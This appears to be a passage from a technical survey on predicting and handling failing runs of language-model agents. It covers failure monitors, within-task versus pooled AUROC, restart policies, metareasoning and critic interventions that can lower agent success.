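The user chooses the share of successful runs that must pass every checkpoint, such as 90%. The program tries six pass rates, from 85% to 100%, at each of the six checkpoints, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. For each combination, it sets the thresholds on one group of runs and simulates all the checkpoints on another. It then picks the combination that saves the most tokens, considering only those that let at least 92% of successful runs pass every checkpoint. The extra two points are a safety margin. If no combination qualifies, the monitor doesn't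 stop any runs.

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved in a third group of runs:

| Environment and model | One checkpoint, 90% of successes kept | Six checkpoints, 90% kept | Six checkpoints, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
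| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The share of successes kept was close to the target on average, but a user who needs a guarantee has to test the finished series on new runs. If the true survival rate were ρ, the chance that all of n successful runs survive would be ρⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 98% therefore requires at least 149 successful runs, with the monitor stopping none of them. For a rate of at least 99%, the minimum is 299. An agent that rarely succeeds would take a long time to produce that many.

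### A monitor that reads the run's text

Many commercial models don't expose their hidden states. Wang, Lyu and colleagues built FailFast, a monitor for coding agents that needs only text (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026). FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on 11 runs per task of an agent using Qwen3.6-27B.

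Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on intermediate progress as well as final outcomes. To measure progress, they replayed the agent's commands and counted how many of the failing tests each intermediate version of the code would pass. They also paired successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages and trained the monitor to score them differently. FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 of at most 100 steps, and it stops a run only after several suspicious scores.

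With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agents, one of which used the commercial model Gemini 3 Flash. The counts below follow from the percentages for 500 test runs with Qwen3.6-27B, of which 333 would have succeeded and 167 would have failed.

| Target false-alarm rate | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
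| 5% | 51 | 16 | 20.4% |
| 10% | 76 | 33 | 28.0% |
| 25% | 114 | 80 | 49.0% |

Failing runs tend to be long, so stopping a few of them saves many tokens. A rule that used only the step count saved 11.4% of tokens at the 5% setting, a little over half as much as FailFast. However, losing 16 successes lowers the agent's success rate from 66.6% to 63.4% unless something replaces the stopped runs.

The second part of the system, RestartSmart, starts a new attempt without the old conversation but keeps the stopped run's code edits as a patch, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. At the 25% setting, this raised the success rate to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens than the agent alone. A cold restart, which discards the edits, reached 66.8%.

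### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that high scores for failure predictors can be misleading. A predictor may score well by recognising hard tasks, on which agents often fail, even if it cannot tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

Their example uses two bug reports from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each one ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and simply gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. There are ten failures and ten successes in total, which form 100 pairs:

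| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Failure scores higher? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Yes | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | No | 0 |

The total credit is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks, is 0.900. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500. The predictor would not help decide which of the ten attempts at a task to stop.

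In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% in the Django example but tiny in a large benchmark, because most pairs then combine runs of different tasks. In the two single-model collections for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it, w is at most 0.07%. At that weight, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 would raise the pooled figure by less than 0.0004 if nothing else changed. Pooled AUROC therefore can't reveal whether a monitor detects failing runs.

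### Comparing attempts at the same task

To measure within-task AUROC, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed repeated attempts by the same model. They used these collections:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 Llama-3 models | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% |
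| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% |

The last column gives the share of model–task combinations with at least one success and one failure, the only ones that can contribute to a within-task AUROC. The first two collections contain coding tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of work. The last collection comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), which trained probes to predict properties of an agent's program up to 50 steps ahead.

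Early in a run, the monitors' within-task AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. EarlyEval, a published predictor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500 because runs of the same task are indistinguishable at that point. Its within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. On the same runs, Dubey's surprise monitor did little better than chance until late in the run.

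Probes trained to predict failure from hidden states performed close to chance. Applied after one, three, five and ten turns, they averaged within-task AUROCs of 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. A probe given an artificial feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, which showed that the method worked. Probes could also use the hidden states to identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on, and the project gives some indication of difficulty.

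Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in written reasoning about maths problems. He used a public set of 128 problems with 256 attempts each and reconstructed a probe that predicts success from the fourth token. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, which is about chance. In a separate set of 192,315 attempts, scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded gave a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

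The hidden states did contain some information about the individual attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes most of the information about difficulty, a new probe reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Much of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without much reasoning.

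These results suggest that the probes of Ruan and colleagues may detect hard tasks rather than failing runs. They tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a probe can learn general signs of difficulty. Their AUROCs pool all tasks. The agents attempted each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times, so the same runs could also be used to calculate an AUROC that compares only attempts at the same task. The probes save tokens either way, but if they do so by detecting hard tasks, the user could save more by skipping those tasks at the start.

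### How accurate an early monitor must be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to be worthwhile. They used recorded runs to simulate a program that had a fixed number of tokens to solve as many tasks as possible. The program already favoured tasks that seemed likely to succeed with few tokens. They then added artificial monitors of varying accuracy that could stop a run after five turns.

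With Laguna-XS.2, stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 at a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 at 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. The monitor must be this accurate because the program can already save tokens by avoiding hard tasks. A user who must attempt every task and would give up a few successes to reduce costs could accept a weaker monitor.

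### Later steps and weaker agents

The signal gets stronger as a run continues. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the increase doesn't come from short runs dropping out. On SWE-rebench, however, the same kind of predictor was still at chance after 20 turns.

The difference may come from the models. SWE-rebench used a stronger model than SWE-agent, and weaker models' failures were easier to predict. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The Llama models showed the same pattern after ten turns, with 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as sending malformed commands, while a strong one may work as it would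 in a successful run and then make one wrong edit. If so, results from small models, such as those of Ruan and colleagues, may not apply to current agents.

### Does training on matched pairs help?

FailFast's design addresses part of the objection. It was trained on successful and failed runs of the same task, and it waits 20 steps before it can raise an alarm, by which time the signal may be stronger. It also saved more tokens than the step-count rule.

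Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested whether such training is enough. They adapted FailFast's monitor, trained it on same-task pairs and applied it to 32,406 SWE-rebench runs, 20,000 tokens into each. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, although most of the agents had run a test by then. The AUROC of a simpler predictor, which counted actions such as edits and tests, rose from 0.52 after 30,000 tokens to 0.56 after 60,000, but only 23% of the runs lasted that long.

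This doesn't refute the original FailFast, because the adapted version wasn't trained on test progress and judged each run at one fixed point. It also doesn't independently confirm Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results, because the two papers share an author and both use the SWE-rebench runs.

Wang and colleagues' cold restarts indirectly test whether FailFast detects failing runs or only hard tasks. If it detected only hard tasks, a stopped run and its replacement would be equally likely to succeed, so restarting would not change the number of successes. With Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% setting, 80 of the 194 stopped runs would have succeeded, and 81 of their replacements did. Across three models and two settings, cold restarts added between 1 and 13 successes per 500 runs, with the largest gain for the weakest model. FailFast may therefore detect some failing runs, but much of its accuracy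 could come from detecting hard tasks.

In another test, a version of the monitor that saw the bug report but not the recent steps still caught 22.8% of failing runs at the 5% setting, compared with 30.5% for the full version. Its decision rule presumably still used the step count. Seeing the recent steps helped, but most of the detections didn't depend on them.

### Using difficulty to allocate computation

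Recognising hard tasks is valuable if the program uses that information before the run starts. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in order solved an average of 53.0. Ranking them by another model's success rate divided by their average token use solved 166.6. A program given the agent's true success rates solved 172.9.

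This comparison favours the ranking because it used average costs from the recorded runs, which nobody would have for new tasks. Information from another model can also mislead. On SWE-rebench, a program solved 46.1 tasks when it started with success rates from a different setting, and 52.5 when it started with none. But difficulty can be predicted without any earlier attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that used only the fixed properties of coding tasks and reached a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on unseen ones. A developer could use such predictions to choose a stronger model or a larger budget, or to send a task to a person.

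### A rule that uses only length

Trace length, like difficulty, can make an evaluation misleading. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared their hidden-state probes with a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far. The baseline's pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the probes' at every point they tested, but its within-task AUROC was only about 0.50.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used length as the baseline in a different test. They studied failed attempts at hard maths problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tried to find the step at which each attempt became unrecoverable. They restarted the reasoning from many points and sampled several continuations from each. They counted an attempt as unrecoverable once the continuations' success rate fell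 to 10% or below and never recovered.

Their length rule always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through an attempt, whatever the attempt contains. With a fraction of 0.7, for example, it picks step 28 of an attempt whose steps run from 0 to 40. A guess counts as right if it is within two steps of the correct step.

For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the decisive step was right in 46.3% of cases and the length rule in 46.9%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on the success rates, which scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%. The rule does well because the decisive step usually comes late. The median position is 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

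The hidden states may contain more than these probes found. An average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of the two training settings. The labels were also noisy, because they were estimated from 4 to 16 continuations at roughly every second step. For about half of the attempts, the program had also read the final hidden state from too early a position.

Probes did better at judging whether a finished attempt was correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the attempts that a single step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of the failed attempts that could still have succeeded until the end. It was therefore worse at detecting the failures that a monitor would most need to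 catch in time.

### What an evaluation needs

To show that a monitor detects failing runs, an evaluation needs several attempts at each task by the same model and must report the within-task AUROC beside the pooled one. Enough tasks must have both successful and failed attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 such tasks for their Laguna-XS.2 probes, enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher but not one of 0.53. The evaluation should also include a predictor that uses only the task and another that uses only the length of the run so far.

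The monitor may use only information available at the time of its decision. Scoring a run when it is 25% complete breaks this rule, because the run's final length is unknown until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a published predictor called Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 when scored at 25% completion, but 0.566 when scored at a fixed step with a similar amount of history.

A monitor that will stop runs has to be compared with stopping the same number at random and with stopping none. Srinivasan and colleagues did this for recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. With SWE-agent and Qwen3.5, restarting the runs that the monitor rated worst solved 20.7% of tasks, about two percentage points more than random restarts. Nearly all of this gain came from choosing which tasks to restart, and only 0.24 points came from choosing between attempts at the same task. Letting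 every run continue solved 28.7%. Continuing was cheaper and more successful than restarting in 216 of the 224 configurations tested.

The evaluation must also count the stopped runs that would have succeeded. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its offline test assumes the program never restarts such a run, which removes the main harm of a false alarm. Wang and colleagues counted these losses, carried out real restarts and included a rule based only on length. They also ran the agent five times on each of their 100 test tasks, which would allow them to calculate a within-task AUROC, but their main results don't include one.

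## When an intervention is worth making

When a monitor flags a run as likely to fail, the program can let it continue, give the agent a hint, start a new attempt, ask a person or give up. Continuing takes time and money, and interrupting may spoil a run that was going well. The best choice depends on these drawbacks as well as on how likely the run is to fail.

### The value of another computation

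In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should treat each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. The benefit comes from making a better decision afterwards, so a computation that cannot affect any decision is worth nothing. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = (expected value of the decision after c and any useful computations that follow) − (expected value of deciding now) − (expected cost of all these computations)

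According to Yaxin Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), the ideal program keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts. By this standard, an agent that reruns an unchanged failing test is wasting its time, because it already knows the result.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, use a task small enough to work through. A program predicts whether a share price will rise or fall, earning 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each round of thinking produces one clue, "up" or "down", and deducts, say, 0.01 points. If the program starts by treating all probabilities of an "up" clue as equally likely, it estimates the probability of a rise as (number of "up" clues + 1) / (number of clues + 2).

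Without any clues, the program has a 1/2 chance of being right, so its expected reward is 0. One clue raises the chance to 2/3 and the expected reward to 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33, so the first clue is clearly worth getting.

A second clue is worth using because the program can follow it with a third if the first two disagree. The second clue alone doesn't raise the expected reward, because it can produce a tie but can't reverse the prediction. With probability 2/3 it agrees with the first, which raises the expected reward to 0.5. With probability 1/3 it disagrees, which leaves a tie and an expected reward of 0. The average stays at 0.33. Using a third clue to break the tie would raise the expected reward in that case from 0 to 0.2, so the average would become 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is a gain of 0.067. After a deduction of 0.013 for the average of 1.33 additional clues, the second clue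 is worth at least 0.053.

The meta-greedy policy is a shortcut that values each computation as if it were the last. It works when each computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise it can stop too early. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. It may take two or more simulations to show that a city is safe, so a program that considers the value of only one may stop too early.

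The exact calculation avoids this mistake but quickly requires too much computation. With five cities and two possible results per simulation, each step has ten possible outcomes, so there are a million sequences of six simulations. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) repeats Russell and Wefald's observation that deciding how to reason is always harder than the underlying problem. The calculation also takes time, and the delay is itself a disadvantage.

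Approximations can still be useful. Russell and Wefald's Othello program, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the one-step shortcut to choose which moves to examine. The program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions, even though the paper showed that the shortcut is untenable in general.

Callaway and colleagues' method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mix of two quantities that are easier to compute, the one-step value and the value of perfect information, and learns the weights by trial and error. They tested it on a task in which a program could run up to 24 simulations before choosing among two to five options. The best possible policy scored 0.660 on average, their method 0.654 and the one-step shortcut 0.60. A program that always ran all the simulations scored 0.20, because the penalty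 for running them outweighed the benefit of better choices.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. Its agent, which explicitly decides which work is worth doing, beat its counterparts in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

### When to stop, and when to check

"Anytime" algorithms always have an answer ready and improve it the longer they run. A route planner, for example, may find a rough delivery route within a second and then keep shortening it. These algorithms need a policy for when the answer is good enough to stop. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) shows how to calculate the best policy in advance.

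Their method needs two things. One is a performance profile, a table compiled from past runs that gives the probability of reaching each level of quality after a further period of computation, given the present level. The other is a measure of how much an answer of quality q is worth at time t, written U(q, t). In the simplest case this is the value of the answer minus the cost of the time spent. The value of being at quality q at time t is then

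V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and the average of V(q′, t + 1)

where q′ is the quality after one more time step. The first option is to stop and the second is to continue. The calculation starts at the last time step, where the program has to stop, and works backwards. The result is a table that gives the better option for every quality and time, so a running program only has to look up its current position.

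The policy so far has the program check its quality at every step and ignores the effort this takes. A check can take a lot of time or computation, for example when a coding agent has to run a long test suite or a second model has to read the transcript. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore add a penalty C for each check. The program now chooses how long to run before the next decision, and whether to check its quality then or stop and use the result it has.

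Suppose a program is looking for a solution worth 100 points. Each minute, it loses 1 point and has a 10% chance of finding one. It can tell whether it has succeeded only by running a check that deducts 5 points.

| Policy | Average value of the answer | Cost of time | Cost of checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every minute | 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Check every 8 minutes | 100 | 14 | 9 | 77 |
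| Stop after 22 minutes without checking | 90 | 22 | 0 | 68 |

Checking every eight minutes is the best policy here. Some runs continue for a few minutes after they have succeeded, but this loses fewer points than the extra checks would. If each check used up more than about 11 points, the program would do better to run for 22 minutes and never check. Monitors for language-model agents often use an arbitrary interval, such as every second or every fifth step. The same calculation could set that interval, given data on how fast the agents improve.

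The method depends on a usable measure of quality. In the travelling salesman problem, where the program looks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, the length of the current tour is easy to measure. But a tour of length 260 is nearly optimal if the best possible length is 250, and poor if it is 100. The program doesn't know the best length, so it has to estimate how much it can still improve the tour. A coding agent with two failing tests has a similar problem, because the number of failing tests doesn't show how hard they are to fix.

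Hansen and Zilberstein also assume that future progress depends only on the present quality, so their policy does not use the recent rate of progress. The performance profile could include the number of steps since the last improvement, but the table would then be larger and require more past runs to fill.

### Restarts

Instead of stopping for good, the program can abandon an attempt and start a new one. This helps when some attempts finish quickly and others get stuck. Let T be the number of steps a run would take to succeed, and suppose the program restarts any run that has not succeeded after c steps. An attempt then takes E[min(T, c)] steps on average, and it succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c). The average number of attempts is 1 / P(T ≤ c), so the expected total is

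E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

If half of all runs finish in 10 steps and the other half never finish, restarting unfinished runs after 10 steps makes every attempt last 10 steps. Half of the attempts succeed, so the expected total is 10 / 0.5 = 20 steps. Without restarts, the expected total is infinite. A cutoff of 50 steps also works, but attempts then last 30 steps on average, so the expected total rises to 30 / 0.5 = 60 steps. A cutoff of 9 steps would stop every run before it could finish.

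Restarting doesn't always help. If a run has the same chance of succeeding at every step, the formula gives the same total for every cutoff. If the chance rises as the run continues, restarting throws away progress. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives an example in which all running times within some range are equally likely. The best cutoff is the longest of those times, which means never restarting.

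When the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to use the same cutoff for every attempt. The attempts are independent, so a failure provides no new information, and the cutoff that was best for the first attempt is also best for the second.

Usually the distribution is unknown. Doubling the cutoff after each failure is a natural approach, but it can be much slower than using a fixed cutoff. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of succeeding after one second and otherwise never ends. Restarting every second takes 100 seconds on average. With doubling, the expected time is infinite, because each new attempt can run twice as long as the one before, while the chance of needing it falls by only 1%.

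Michael Luby and colleagues solved this problem in 1993 with the following sequence of cutoffs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The program extends the sequence by repeating everything so far and then adding the next power of two. It therefore makes many short attempts and few long ones, spending about the same total time on each length. If the best strategy with full knowledge takes O steps on average, this one takes at most a constant multiple of O log O. Luby and colleagues proved that no strategy without such knowledge can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

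Not knowing how long a successful run takes still wastes steps. In the example where successful runs take 10 steps, the program uses 64 steps on shorter attempts before it first allows a run to continue for 16. A developer who knows that no run succeeds in fewer than 10 steps can avoid this by making 10 steps the unit for attempt lengths.

Ashur and Har-Peled describe a simpler strategy that is also optimal in this sense. The program picks each cutoff t at random, with probability proportional to 1/t². They also suggest pausing runs instead of ending them, so the program can resume one when it picks a longer cutoff.

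These results assume that restarting loses nothing, that the program can recognise success, and that each new attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the first, which limits how far they apply to language-model agents. An agent that restarts after 40 steps of reading code loses that work, and an agent may finish with a wrong answer that looks right. The third assumption fails if half of the tasks, rather than half of the attempts at each task, are impossible, because restarting an impossible task never helps. This may partly explain why Srinivasan and colleagues found continuing better than restarting in almost every configuration they tested.

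### How people decide to give up

People face the same choice in an exam, where time spent on one question leaves less for the others. According to an older model, which goes back to Nelson and Narens, a person sets a target confidence and keeps thinking until they reach it. Ackerman (2026) points out in *It's Time to Opt Out* that this would mean thinking forever about a question that is too hard. The model also implies that people should be about equally confident in all their final answers, however long these took, but they are usually less confident in the slow ones.

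Ackerman's 2014 diminishing criterion model explains both facts. In the model, people require less confidence as time passes, and they also have a time limit. Someone might insist on being 90% sure after ten seconds but settle for 60% after a minute.

She tested this with word puzzles in which people look for one word that forms a phrase with each of three others. For example, "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Participants rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Confidence tended to rise as they worked on a puzzle, but their final confidence was lower on puzzles that took longer. The pattern remained when they were allowed to answer "I don't know", which they did about a quarter of the time. Only 55% of the solutions they submitted were right, so if anything they gave up too seldom. They took 44 seconds on average to give up, compared with 26 seconds to submit a solution.

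In three new experiments with 596 people, Ackerman found that the confidence level at which people give up stayed about the same however long they had been thinking. It also didn't depend on the incentives or on whether the button was labelled "don't know", "skip" or "help". Her new model therefore has three rules: a falling confidence threshold for submitting an answer, a stable one for giving up, and a time limit.

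Oh's maths solver, by contrast, required the same score, 0.85, on every attempt and stopped after three. A falling threshold can make sense for a program too, since a long run of failed attempts suggests that the problem is hard and that more work will bring little. But it isn't always the best policy. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Hammar and colleagues, who analysed when a language model should stop revising its answer and derived a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds are left.

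Language models also seem to divide their effort differently from people. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) compared people with six open reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. The models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, so both responded to difficulty. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on those they solved than on those they failed, while the models wrote more when they failed. Apparently, people abandoned some unpromising attempts early and the models kept going. The result was less clear on a relational reasoning task. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the successful and failed attempts at a puzzle came from different models. The models' result may therefore partly reflect weaker models writing more and failing more.

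### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

For a monitor that interrupts an agent, the costs and benefits can be counted in runs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare an agent working alone with the same agent plus a critic, a model that predicts failure and intervenes. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of these failures that become successes with the critic. The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

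pr − (1 − p)d

Intervening increases the number of successful tasks when p > d / (r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successes it turns into failures. For example, suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and both r and d are 20%. The critic fixes 8 of the 40 failures but causes 12 of the 60 successes to fail, a net loss of four. When r and d are equal, the intervention helps only if the agent would fail more than half of its tasks without it.

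The condition, which counts every run equally, resembles the one Anderson and colleagues derived for the metacognitive loop. A user who loses more from a spoiled run than they gain from a rescued one needs a higher threshold.

Both rates depend on the monitor's accuracy and the intervention's effect. Suppose a monitor flags 75% of failing runs and 20% of good ones, and an intervention rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts but spoils 50% of the good ones. Then r = 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, d = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 5% would lower d to 0.025 and the threshold to 0.14. A gentler intervention that spoiled only 12.5% of the good runs it interrupted would lower both by the same amount.

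### The household pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a small pilot before using a critic. They tried this on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks by text commands, with the small model Qwen-3-8B and 50 tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%. The threshold is therefore

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

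The failure rate of 0.89 is above this threshold, so the critic should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues report 4.7, and the difference comes from rounding. The percentages match 150 runs, presumably three for each task, in which the critic turned 16 of 134 failures into successes and 9 of 16 successes into failures.

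The formula only restates how many runs changed in each direction, so this agreement is not evidence for it. A proper test would check whether a pilot predicts later results. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose by 2.8 points with the better of two interventions, from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). The pilot's estimate was therefore in the right direction but too large.

A pilot of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successful runs that an intervention could disrupt. The 56% disruption rate is based on only 16 runs. If the true rates were 75% for disruption and 8% for recovery, which the pilot doesn't rule out, the threshold would be 0.90 and the critic would do slight harm.

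### A critic that made an agent much worse

The main experiments used a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. After each proposed action, the critic estimated the probability that the run would fail and intervened if that probability exceeded 0.6, up to three times per run. In one version, called rollback, the program undid the latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the other, it kept the action but warned the agent that it might lead to failure and told the agent to reconsider.

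The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 across all three agents on tasks held out from training. The table shows the agents' success rates without the critic and with each intervention, with the critic's probabilities unadjusted. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, and GAIA contains varied assistant tasks that often involve web searches.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
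|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

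With rollbacks, MiniMax-M2.1's success on HotPotQA fell by 26 points. Much of the drop came from runs that never produced an answer, whose share rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one run, a Qwen-3-8B agent was asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately, but the critic intervened. The agent then began a search, which triggered another intervention, and this continued until it ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

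Some interventions made the agent look something up, which helped in some cases and did harm in others. When asked which programme a presenter had hosted from 1962 to 1999, the agent guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After three interventions it did the research and found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*.

In every analysed run that an intervention spoiled, the agent alone would have solved the task within its first two steps. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend banning interventions before the third step, which they estimate would recover two or three points. Waiting has a drawback on harder tasks, though. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B did no better with a critic that could intervene only late in the run.

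The critic's AUROC was high despite these results, at 0.90 even for MiniMax-M2.1, the agent that interventions harmed most. This may partly reflect an ability to recognise hard tasks, because the AUROC pools steps from different tasks, only 21 of which were in the test set. The critic also interrupted many good runs. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B solved 58 alone, but the critic intervened at least three times in 78. This means that at least 36 of the tasks the agent could solve alone had three or more interventions.

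A higher threshold did not solve the problem. With adjusted probabilities and rollbacks, Qwen-3-8B did worse than its unaided 57% at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. Vasudev and colleagues also compared the critic with simpler rules for when to roll back:

| When the program intervened | Success on HotPotQA |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
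| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

At the standard threshold, the critic's interventions were only two points better than random ones made at the same rate, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all.

Replacing the standard warning with more detailed feedback, a short explanation written by the agent's own model, had mixed effects. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unaided rate, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

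### A larger critic and a perfect one

Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but none predicted as well as the small critic, which had an AUROC of 0.936. The large critic trained with the same settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four large versions reached 0.927. The researchers suggest that the training data were too limited for a larger model to learn more. They tested the large critics only on prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to their interventions.

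To find the most that better prediction could achieve, they calculated what would happen if the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result:

| Agent's model on HotPotQA | No critic | Perfect critic | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
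| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

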